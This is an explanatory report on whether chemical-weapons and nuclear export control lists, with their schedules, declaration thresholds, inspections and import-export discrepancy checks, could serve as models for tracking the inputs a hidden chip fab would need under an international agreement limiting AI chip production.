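# Chemical and Nuclear Control Lists as Models for Tracking Semiconductor Inputs

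## What control lists do, and what a chip factory buys

A control list is an official list of goods that governments license, record or inspect because buyers could use them to make weapons. Two international systems rely on such lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) into three Schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely civilians use them. Each State Party (member state) declares what its industry does with them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven exporting governments started in 1975, keeps a Trigger List of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use and a Dual-Use List of industrial items that could also serve a nuclear weapons programme. Its members undertake to license exports of both.

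Some researchers now ask whether the same method could work for computer chips. Suppose a group of states agreed to limit how many AI chips they make. Inspectors could count the output of every declared fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers), but they would miss the output of an undeclared one. That fab would still need wafers, gases, machines and spare parts from suppliers, and a control list could reveal its purchases of these chip inputs. For that reason, proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) already call for control over some of them.

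How much such a list would add is open to dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They worry that developers may later learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power. A smaller, simpler fab would then be enough to break the agreement, and tracking chipmaking equipment would matter more. Even so, they think a hidden data centre would be harder to find than a hidden fab. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judge a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build, and suggest that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. They list tracking raw materials and parts as an option, but doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI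 to be worth following. That doubt is stronger for some inputs than for others.

### Licences, declarations and inspections

A list can do three jobs. It can stop a sale, make a sale visible, or give inspectors grounds for a visit.

An exporter must apply to its own government for a licence before shipping a listed item, and an official either grants the licence or stops the sale by refusing it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says that each government decides under its national law and that the group takes no collective decision on any application. Refusals are rare. The group reports that few parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have ever been refused an export, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting and inspection of nuclear material and facilities. Most applications therefore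 end in a sale, which leaves a record of the buyer and purpose in the exporting country.

A declaration reports a sale to an international body without restricting it. The same list can be used for both export controls and declarations. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, the group's list of nuclear equipment was also the basis for an annex to the Agency's model Additional Protocol, under which states report international transfers of sensitive items. How much a declaration reveals depends on how detailed it is. BIS, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tells American companies that it combines their yearly reports on chemical imports and exports into a national total and does not forward company-specific information from them to the OPCW. Such a total could show that a country had bought more of something,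 but not that the buyer was an unknown firm, which is what an investigator looking for a hidden fab would most want to know.

Inspection adds a physical check. WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025), from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, describes regular visits to declared sites, which test whether the declarations are accurate, and challenge inspections, which take place on request. Regular visits cover only what a state has declared. BIS notes that firms which only report imports or exports do not count as declared and face no inspection at all. Under the American rules reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a challenge inspection can reach any facility or location under a State Party's jurisdiction, declared or not. Only a challenge inspection would reach an undeclared factory, and the state requesting it would need some reason to name that building,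 which an odd pattern of purchases could supply.

### The rules around a list

Most of the goods on both lists are dual use, meaning they have civilian as well as military uses. Neither system simply bans them, because a ban would also block the civilian trade. For example, OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* places triethanolamine on Schedule 3 as a precursor of nitrogen mustard gas, and also notes that manufacturers put it in shampoo and bubble bath.

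A declaration threshold limits paperwork by exempting small quantities. Under the Convention, thresholds are set by yearly quantity. According to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025), a site must file a declaration once it has produced, processed or consumed more than 100 kilograms of most chemicals in part A of that Schedule, and the OPCW may inspect only above ten times the declaration quantity. A plant that used 300 kilograms in a year would therefore have to file a declaration but would not face routine inspection. Lower thresholds give officials more information but create more work for them and for firms. Thresholds also suit some goods better than others, since a fab might need tonnes of one chemical but only a single unit of a machine.

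An end-use statement is a written undertaking by the buyer, or the buyer's government, about what an item is for, where it will be and that it will not be passed on. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) ask suppliers to obtain two documents before they authorise a transfer. The first is the end-user's statement of the uses and their locations, and the second is an assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will serve a nuclear explosive activity or a part of the fuel cycle outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country. Officials who read the statement should judge whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. Much of the statement's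 value comes from this check, because a dishonest buyer will sign whatever the form requires.

A catch-all control covers goods that no list mentions. Under a rule the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2004, its members should require a licence for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity. Every list has gaps, and this rule closes them only when someone already knows or suspects something about the customer. The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches beyond its own list through a broad definition. The negotiators' draft, held in the United Nations digital library, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill or harm through its action on life processes, and the Schedules only identify the ones that states subject to verification.

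Under two-sided reporting, the exporting and importing states each report the same transfer so that a third party can compare the two reports. Tax offices do this with wages when they compare the employer's figure with the employee's. A gap larger than the declaration threshold is a transfer discrepancy, and these are common enough that the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) devotes an annex to resolving them. Most everyday mismatches have mundane causes, as they do with wages, which limits what any single one can prove.

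### Where lists fail

End-use statements and site visits exist to prevent diversion, in which a buyer truthfully declares an item when it arrives and later moves it to a prohibited use or user. The records are complete and were correct when they were written.

An unreported import is missing from at least one side's declarations. If the other side reports it honestly, comparing the two sets of declarations can expose it. If neither side reports it, the declarations agree, and the only evidence is outside the reporting system, in shipping papers, bank records or the memories of former employees.

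Domestic production leaves no border crossing to report. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, evidence from the early 1990s showed that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought industrial goods that were on no list and used them to build Trigger List items. The group responded with the Dual-Use List of 1992, which moved control one step up the supply chain, from the finished equipment to some of the tools for making it. A determined state can respond by making those tools itself, and with each step further up the chain, the goods it needs become more ordinary and have more innocent buyers. The word "replica" in the end-use assurance is also meant to address domestic production, but it binds only those who bought an original under the guidelines. The Convention covers domestic production better than the nuclear lists do, because a State Party must declare what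 its plants produce and consume as well as what they trade, though this still depends on the state's honesty about which plants exist.

Nuclear inspectors check a state's declared accounts of nuclear material through on-site measurement and surveillance, and they treat the search for secret facilities as a separate task, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). A hidden fab would mostly call for that kind of search. It might combine machines diverted from a declared fab, materials from unreported shipments and locally made tools.

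### What a leading-edge fab buys

The most advanced chip factories, called leading-edge fabs, make the processors that AI systems run on. Each wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, goes through the same cycle dozens of times. A deposition tool coats it with a thin film, and another machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film. A lithography tool projects a circuit pattern onto the resist through a photomask, which works like a stencil. An etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and wet chemicals wash away the residue. The deposition and etching steps also use gases. Machine parts wear out with use, and the industry analysis firm TechInsights counts these equipment consumables among the critical materials it tracks.

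Chipmakers worldwide spent $45.8 billion on wafer-fab materials in 2025, according to the trade association SEMI (2026). IHS Markit ranked wafers as the largest share of consumption in 2022, ahead of gases and wet chemicals.

The table shows who makes the main inputs and who else buys them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated the shares for etching and deposition tools from 2024 revenue. The photomask shares come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from about 2021. The wafer, resist and gas figures come from BENS, a US association of business executives, and are undated and probably older.

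| Input | Who makes it | Who else buys it | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools | ASML of the Netherlands, alone | Only makers of the most advanced chips | Lin |
| Dry etching tools | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | Fabs of many generations | CSET |
| Deposition tools | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | Fabs of many generations | CSET |
| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% | Nobody: each set carries one chip design | Lin |
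| Photoresists | Japan about 90% | All fabs; EUV types only at the leading edge | BENS |
| Silicon wafers | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Germany 14%, South Korea 10% | All chipmakers | BENS |
| Gases (about 49 kinds) | US, Japanese, French and South Korean firms hold half the market | Hospitals, welders, food packers | BENS |
| Wet chemicals | Many chemical firms; fewer for the purest grades | Fertiliser, metal and cleaning industries | |
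| Spare parts | Often the maker of the tool | Owners of the same tool | |

Having few sellers helps a control list only if there are also few buyers. EUV tools and EUV photoresists have few of both. Wafers have few sellers but many buyers, including firms that make chips for washing machines. Bulk gases and acids have many sellers and many buyers, and Scher and Thiergart's doubt about raw materials applies most strongly to them. Some gas also never reaches a border. Air Liquide, a French supplier, delivers gas by pipeline or generates it at the customer's site as well as shipping it in cylinders, according to a market summary from MarketPublishers.

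Fabs also buy materials more often than tools. A fab buys a lithography tool once and keeps it for years, so one missed sale leaves a lasting gap in the record, but resists and gases run out. TrendForce, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that major chipmakers hold several weeks to a few months of key materials. A hidden fab with similar stocks would have to keep buying more.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, which presents the dataset behind CSET's figures, assigns each firm to the country of its ultimate parent, so the shares in the table don't always reflect where tools ship from. CSET found that Chinese firms raised their share of deposition tools from 2% to 7% between 2019 and 2024, and their share of dry etching tools by nine percentage points, but gained almost nothing in lithography. Import records would therefore become less useful for tracking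 etching tools well before they did for lithography tools. CSET's data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so domestic production may already be larger than these figures suggest.

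## The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and yearly declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover goods as varied as those a chip factory buys. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to own a nerve agent, while factories make some precursors by the thousand tonnes. No single reporting rule would have suited both, so the negotiators wrote three lists of chemicals that states must report, separate from a general ban that covers every toxic chemical.

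Under Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A waterworks, for example, may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Chlorine is on no Schedule, but it is still a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it on people. The condition about quantities matters because inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can ask why a plant that uses five tonnes of a precursor a year has five hundred in its tanks.

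The Schedules only mark what states must declare, so a government cannot justify an agent by saying it is unlisted. However, inspectors are much less likely to learn about unlisted agents.

### Which Schedule a chemical belongs to

The annex gives guidelines for each Schedule. States weigh them together, so a chemical need not meet every one.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons. It also covers chemicals that pose a high risk for other reasons, such as having a structure close to that of a listed agent or being used in the last step of making one. Having little or no peaceful use is another reason for listing a chemical. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are in Schedule 1. Some Schedule 1 chemicals do have small lawful markets. For example, laboratories that monitor shellfish poisoning use the toxin saxitoxin to calibrate their tests,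 according to the OPCW's guide to controlled chemicals.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, often because they are important in making a Schedule 1 agent, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in water-based inks, dyes and some resins. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or are important in making them, but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

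Phosgene shows how much commercial volume affects a chemical's schedule. It has been a chemical weapon, which is one of the grounds for Schedule 1, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers need it on an industrial scale. The drafters accepted weaker control over a proven weapon to avoid burdening a large civilian trade. Anyone ranking chip inputs this way would face the same choice over materials that every chipmaker buys.

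Some entries name one chemical, and others cover a family defined by its chemical structure, with exemptions for particular commercial products. Family entries let governments cover new variants without amending the list, but they also make the list harder to use, because a customs officer or sales clerk may not recognise that a chemical sold under an unfamiliar trade name belongs to a listed family.

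### What a site must declare

The table gives the yearly quantities at which a site must file a declaration and at which inspectors may visit it. The figures come from the Convention's Verification Annex.

| Chemical | Activity that counts | Declare above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
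| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk (BZ, a neurotoxic chemical) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B (precursors) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes for the whole site | 200 tonnes |
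| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes |

A State Party may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must carry out most of its production in a single small facility, and it must describe the facility's location and equipment to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins.

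The last two rows cover chemicals that are not on any Schedule. Inspectors visit sites that make them to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The rule excludes sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, but it still covers thousands of ordinary factories.

The second column matters most for chips. Under the Convention, producing a chemical means forming it through a reaction, processing it means changing it only physically, for instance by purifying it, and consuming it means converting it into another chemical. A Schedule 2 site must declare any of these activities, but a Schedule 3 site must declare only production, so a factory could buy and use up any amount of a Schedule 3 chemical without filing a site declaration. Because a fab buys most of its inputs, a list modeled on Schedule 3 would cover the gas company and the wafer maker but miss the fab, while one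 modeled on Schedule 2 would cover all three.

Declarations also differ in how detailed they are. For each chemical, a Schedule 2 site reports the exact amounts it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, along with the purpose, the plant's capacity and the building where the work takes place. A Schedule 3 site reports its production only as a range. One of these ranges runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a site could increase its output eightfold without its declaration changing.

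Sites generally need not declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. They must do so only when the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the treaty. The Convention itself sets no percentage cut-off and leaves that to guidelines that the member states approve.

Governments collect these reports and send them to the OPCW each year. Declarations of past activity are due 90 days after the end of the year, so those for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026, according to the OPCW (2026). Forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 are due 60 days before the year begins, and a site must report any activity added after that at least five days before the activity starts. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 governments that filed declarations of past activity met the deadline.

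### Twelve tonnes in Schedule 2 and in Schedule 3

Suppose a plant that has never handled a listed chemical makes 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 part B precursor in 2025. The threshold for declaring is one tonne, so its government should have forecast the production by early November 2024 and must report the actual tonnage by the end of March 2026. The OPCW may also inspect the plant, because its output is above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

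*Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the rules for that visit. The plant should receive an initial inspection within a year of its first declaration. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They check that output matches the declaration, that nobody has diverted the precursor and that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and they may consult the plant's records to do so. They also judge how risky the site is, partly from how easily its owner could convert it to make toxic chemicals, and this judgement affects how often they return.

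The rule covers the previous three calendar years, so if the plant stopped production at the end of 2025, it would remain open to inspection until the end of 2028. A customer that bought all 12 tonnes and converted them into another chemical would also have to file a declaration, because it would have consumed more than one tonne of a part B chemical. The OPCW could then compare the seller's declaration with the buyer's, even if the chemical never crossed a border.

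If the precursor were in Schedule 3, the plant's 12 tonnes would be far below the 30-tonne threshold. The UK government's guide for firms, *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), asks for a forecast only from sites that will produce more than that. Neither the plant nor its customer would file anything, and inspectors would have no reason to visit either. At most, the 12 tonnes would be counted in a national production total. Doubling the output would not change these duties.

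The difference comes entirely from how the drafters classified the chemical. A control list for chip inputs would also depend on how its drafters classified each input, because a hidden fab running at low volume might stay below any threshold set high enough to exempt large commercial buyers.

### Rules for trade

The sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. Only another State Party may receive the chemical, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it may not pass the chemical on to a third country. States have relaxed the notice period once, to allow notification by the time of transfer for shipments of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both states involved had notified and declared 28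 of them, according to the OPCW's report on its work in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

No State Party may sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a country outside the Convention or buy them from one. This ban took effect in 2000, three years after the treaty did. Until then, exporters could sell to such countries if they obtained an end-use certificate. The Convention had 193 members by the end of 2024, so the ban now affects trade with only a few countries.

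Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-members, and for them the certificate remains. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets out its contents. The certificate must come from the government of the receiving country, and it must state:

- that the chemicals will serve only purposes the Convention permits;
- that nobody will transfer them onward;
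- their types and quantities;
- their end use or end uses;
- the names and addresses of the end users.

National trade totals omit the names and addresses. The rules require the exporting government to obtain the certificate but not to send it to the OPCW, so the names and addresses stay in that government's files unless it decides to share them. Few shipments need a certificate. According to the same annual report, seven member states declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members.

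Member states can trade Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals with each other without a certificate or advance notice. After each year ends, each government reports its total imports and exports of each chemical by partner country. The importing and exporting countries' figures often do not match.

### Two hundred inspections in 2024

The OPCW's inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 2024, the number its member states had budgeted for. The table compares those visits with the number of sites that governments had declared by the end of that year. The last column divides eligible sites by visits to show how long inspectors would need to visit every eligible site once at the 2024 pace.

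| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 |

Inspections only partly follow risk. A Schedule 1 facility can expect one every two or three years, and a Schedule 2 plant about every five. Schedule 3 sites are inspected no more often than sites whose chemicals are on no list. Visits to unscheduled sites are also shorter and less intensive, taking about eight inspector-days each in 2024, compared with 18 for Schedule 2.

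The treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together, the maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive at most eight inspections. The cap of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so the share of sites that can be inspected is smallest in the countries with the largest chemical industries. A country with 1,000 sites would have at most 2% of them inspected in any year.

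Inspectors carried out 241 industry visits a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, the first years of the pandemic, and has not returned to its old level. Inspectors also took and analysed samples on fewer visits, with 11 in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024.

In its 2024 inspections, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", its term for open questions about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, though the annual report does not describe them. After 108 inspections, more than half of the total, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Declaration errors also led inspectors to three unscheduled-chemical sites that did not qualify for inspection.

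### What a nearly clean record can show

The record is decent evidence about the declared sites. Inspectors choose unscheduled sites by weighted random selection, so the 137 visits work roughly like a survey. If about 98 of the 4,441 eligible sites (2.2%) had contained something that an inspector would recognise as a breach, a random sample of 137 would have missed all of them only about one time in twenty. It is therefore unlikely that as many as a hundred declared sites were in visible breach, although several dozen could have been. The weighting makes this estimate rougher, and the estimate covers only what inspectors can notice during a visit. Visits to unscheduled and Schedule 3 sites are limited to 24 hours unless the state agrees to more, and inspectors see the records only if the state agrees that this would help.

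Advance notice weakens the evidence a little further. Governments are told at least 120 hours (five days) before an inspection of a plant that makes Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals. An operator with something to hide would have that time to prepare, and inspectors seldom take the samples that might reveal what was there before.

The record contains almost nothing about undeclared sites. A background paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) notes that States Parties must identify and declare the relevant facilities themselves. In 2024, inspectors found three sites that governments had declared by mistake, but routine inspections would not have found sites that governments had wrongly left out, because inspectors visit only declared sites. The best-known case of omission is Syria's declaration, which OPCW staff disputed for a decade.

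DESNZ (2016), the department that applies the Convention in the United Kingdom, modestly describes verification as a confidence-building measure that should also deter breaches. By that standard the system works reasonably well. Companies that declare a plant know that inspectors may arrive, and other countries know that outside inspectors have checked a sample of such plants. Governments need other methods to find secret factories.

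Declarations can still help such a government. Any State Party may ask the OPCW for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled producers, with names, addresses and main activities. If its intelligence service knows of a large chemical plant that is missing from the list, the government has reason to ask questions. A register of fabs would likewise help detection mainly by making any unregistered fab suspicious, whatever inspectors found at the registered ones.

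### Inspections on request

A state with such a suspicion can ask for a challenge inspection. The treaty encourages it to seek an explanation first but does not require it to. It can send its question through the Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments that oversees the OPCW's work, and the other state then has ten days to answer.

The inspection procedure is fast. The requesting state names the site, gives its coordinates and if possible a map, and sets out the information that led to its concern. The OPCW's Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour. The suspected state learns of it at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither of the two states involved may vote. After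 landing, the team should reach the edge of the site within 36 hours if the host accepts the boundary drawn by the requesting state. The host could therefore have about two days' warning before the team reaches the site, which would hardly be enough to empty a fab of its machines.

During an inspection, the host state may shield from inspectors any sensitive installations and confidential information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way, and the final report must assess how much access it gave. Chipmakers guard their process recipes closely, so they would probably insist on a similar arrangement.

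No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report. No earlier request is publicly known, though the staff continue to train for one. States are probably reluctant partly because a request amounts to accusing another government, obliges the accuser to reveal some of what it knows, and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. If the Council decides that a state has abused the procedure, it may also consider charging that state some of the cost.

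Governments might be similarly reluctant to request inspections under a chip agreement that copied this rule. The right to inspect any site may still deter a government from building in secret, but after so many years without a request, nobody knows how a suspected state would respond to inspectors at its border.

### Changing the Schedules

States can amend the Schedules more easily than the treaty itself. An amendment to the main articles needs a special conference, a majority of all members with no vote against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. To change the annex on chemicals, which contains the Schedules, a state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends approval and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change is adopted and normally takes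 effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. If a member objects, all the member states decide at their next regular conference.

If everyone used the full time and nobody objected, a new entry would take about 14 months. The same short route covers technical changes to most of the reporting and inspection rules, including the thresholds, but states can change the rules for challenge inspections only through a full amendment.

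Member states have changed the Schedules once, in a 2019 decision that took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised edition, 2022). The decision added four entries to Schedule 1, three for nerve agents of the group commonly known as Novichoks and one for a group of carbamates, another class of toxic chemicals. A would-be assassin had used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack was already illegal under the general definition, but states did not have to declare the agent as a Schedule 1 chemical until more than two years later.

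The Schedules changed only once in more than two decades, which was tolerable for chemical weapons because the 1997 list already included most of the agents that armies stockpiled in the twentieth century. Chipmakers adopt new materials and tools with each generation of chips, every few years, so a list of chip inputs updated as rarely would soon be out of date.

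## Import and export declarations that do not match

The OPCW's Technical Secretariat compares each exporting state's yearly trade totals with the importing state's. It counts a gap as a transfer discrepancy only if it exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne for Schedule 2 precursors.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of discrepancy. In one, a state declares an export and its partner declares nothing. In the other, both declare the trade, but their figures are too far apart.

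Import and export declarations are probably the most interesting part of the Convention for anyone looking for a hidden fab, because they create a record of purchases that the buyer's government cannot change on its own. However, the two declarations do not match for about seven in ten of the larger trades.

### Fifty-five tonnes out, twenty tonnes in

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, which helps officials explain such gaps, includes a worked example. State A declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to State B in 2019, but State B declares importing only 20 tonnes. The 35-tonne gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the Secretariat sends a letter about it.

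The two states also trade a second Schedule 3 chemical. State A counts 11 tonnes of exports, which the rules let it declare as "<30 tonnes", and State B declares 32 tonnes of imports. The Secretariat reports no discrepancy.

State A's officials then check their records and find that they had filed 20 tonnes of the second chemical under the name of the first. Their corrected exports are 35 tonnes of the first chemical and 31 of the second, against State B's 20 and 32. The gaps of 15 tonnes and one tonne are both below the threshold, so neither counts as a discrepancy. State A must still amend its declaration for the second chemical, because 31 tonnes is a declarable amount.

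Nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. The rule is reasonable for an office with hundreds of discrepancies to pursue, but it lets a state resolve one without accounting for all of the chemical.

### The record since 2019

The table covers 2019 to 2023, except 2022. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center, and the rest come from the OPCW's annual reports. Because states report yearly totals, a "transfer" here presumably means a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which may include many shipments.

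| Year of trade | Transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Discrepancies as a share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The Stimson Center found similar rates in the years before 2019. In 2023, 124 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, and 59 states traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals. Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals grew by 38% from 2021 to 2023, but the number of discrepancies fell slightly.

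Part of the high rate comes from defining a discrepancy by a fixed quantity rather than a percentage. Two countries that trade 10,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare amounts within 0.3% of each other to avoid a discrepancy. Few customs offices keep records that precise, so the largest and most ordinary trades are among the most likely to produce discrepancies.

### Why honest reports differ

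Some mismatches come from simple mistakes. The OPCW lists typing errors, litres reported as kilograms, kilograms reported as tonnes, and confusion over punctuation, since "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. Officials also mistake one listed chemical for another, as in the worked example.

Other gaps arise even when both governments follow their own rules. Under guidelines the member states approved in 2000, nobody has to declare a mixture containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor, but governments may set a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts every mixture above 10% and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing state uses the 30% limit and declares 21 tonnes.

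Two states can report different totals for the same trade even if they have the same rule. Suppose both require a firm to report its trade in a Schedule 2 precursor only if it handles a tonne or more. One exporter ships 1.2 tonnes to an importer, and several smaller exporters, each shipping less than a tonne, send it another 1.4 tonnes in total. The exporting state counts 1.2 tonnes and the importing state counts 2.6. Under the Convention, states are supposed to add up all the trade before applying the threshold, but some national laws apply it to each company.

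Timing and geography also cause mismatches. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the export appears in one year's declaration and the import in the next, so one cargo can create two discrepancies. An exporter may name the country where the goods changed ships instead of the country that received them. Goods can also pass through a free port, a zone with relaxed customs rules, without the knowledge of the government responsible for the port.

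A single shipment can produce several discrepancies when the two countries declare it under different registry numbers. Chemists use these numbers to identify substances, and some mixtures have their own. In another OPCW example, the exporter declares 58 tonnes under the mixture's number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, so nothing is missing, but the comparison produces three discrepancies.

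Some states send no declaration at all, and some gaps remain after both governments have checked their figures. For those, the reply form has the option "not identified", which confirms the original declaration.

### What governments have done about it

When a government receives a discrepancy letter, it looks for the cause, selects one from the list on the form and sends back any corrected figures. Finding the cause can take some work because officials have to check the company records behind the national total. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says the responsible office contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect its data. For most errors in the declared figures, the government's reply counts as permission for the Secretariat to amend the declaration.

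The OPCW also trains officials. In October 2024, 28 people from 16 countries met in Madrid to compare ways of resolving discrepancies, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025). Customs officers from nine mostly Portuguese-speaking countries attended a workshop in Luanda that December. The OPCW has worked with the World Customs Organization on the codes customs officers use to classify goods, so that officers can recognise the most traded listed chemicals at the border.

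Harmonising the rules has been slower. In December 2009, the member states agreed on concentration limits for the more dangerous part of Schedule 2 and asked every government to apply them as soon as practicable. In 2025, the OPCW was still asking which governments had done so, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*.

These efforts may have kept the problem from growing, but the discrepancy rate in 2023 was almost the same as in 2019. This suggests that most mismatches come from how the system collects data and that reminding officials to be careful will not remove them.

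### Whether a discrepancy has exposed a diversion

The OPCW's annual reports for 2021, 2022 and 2024 mention no diversion in their passages on discrepancies. Each gives the number of discrepancies for the year and notes that the staff are following up with governments, but none gives the number that governments explained.

This is weak evidence that no diversion has come to light. The correspondence is confidential, and officials who reply by email must refer to each case by a code and omit the other country's name. The reply form has no entry for diversion. A government that discovered one would presumably report it some other way, and a government responsible for one could choose "not identified" and repeat its original figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the comparison has ever revealed a diversion.

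### One diversion among 567

An importing government might hide a diversion by leaving a purchase out of its declaration. If only one of the 567 discrepancies for 2023 had this cause, an investigator who picked a discrepancy at random would have a 0.18% chance of finding it, compared with 0.12% when picking from all 807 transfers above the threshold. Comparing declarations would make the chance only about 1.4 times higher, because about 70% of the honest trades also have discrepancies.

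Investigators would look more closely than that. If they examined the shipping papers for all 567 cases with a method that flags 90% of real diversions, the outcome would depend on how often the method also flagged innocent mismatches.

| Innocent mismatches flagged by mistake | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged case is the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 113 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 28 | 3% |
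| 1% | 6 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 61% |

Even if investigators misjudged only 5% of innocent cases, which would be good for paperwork in dozens of languages, about 31 of every 32 cases they flagged would be innocent. For a flagged case to be more likely real than not, they could misjudge only about one innocent case in 600.

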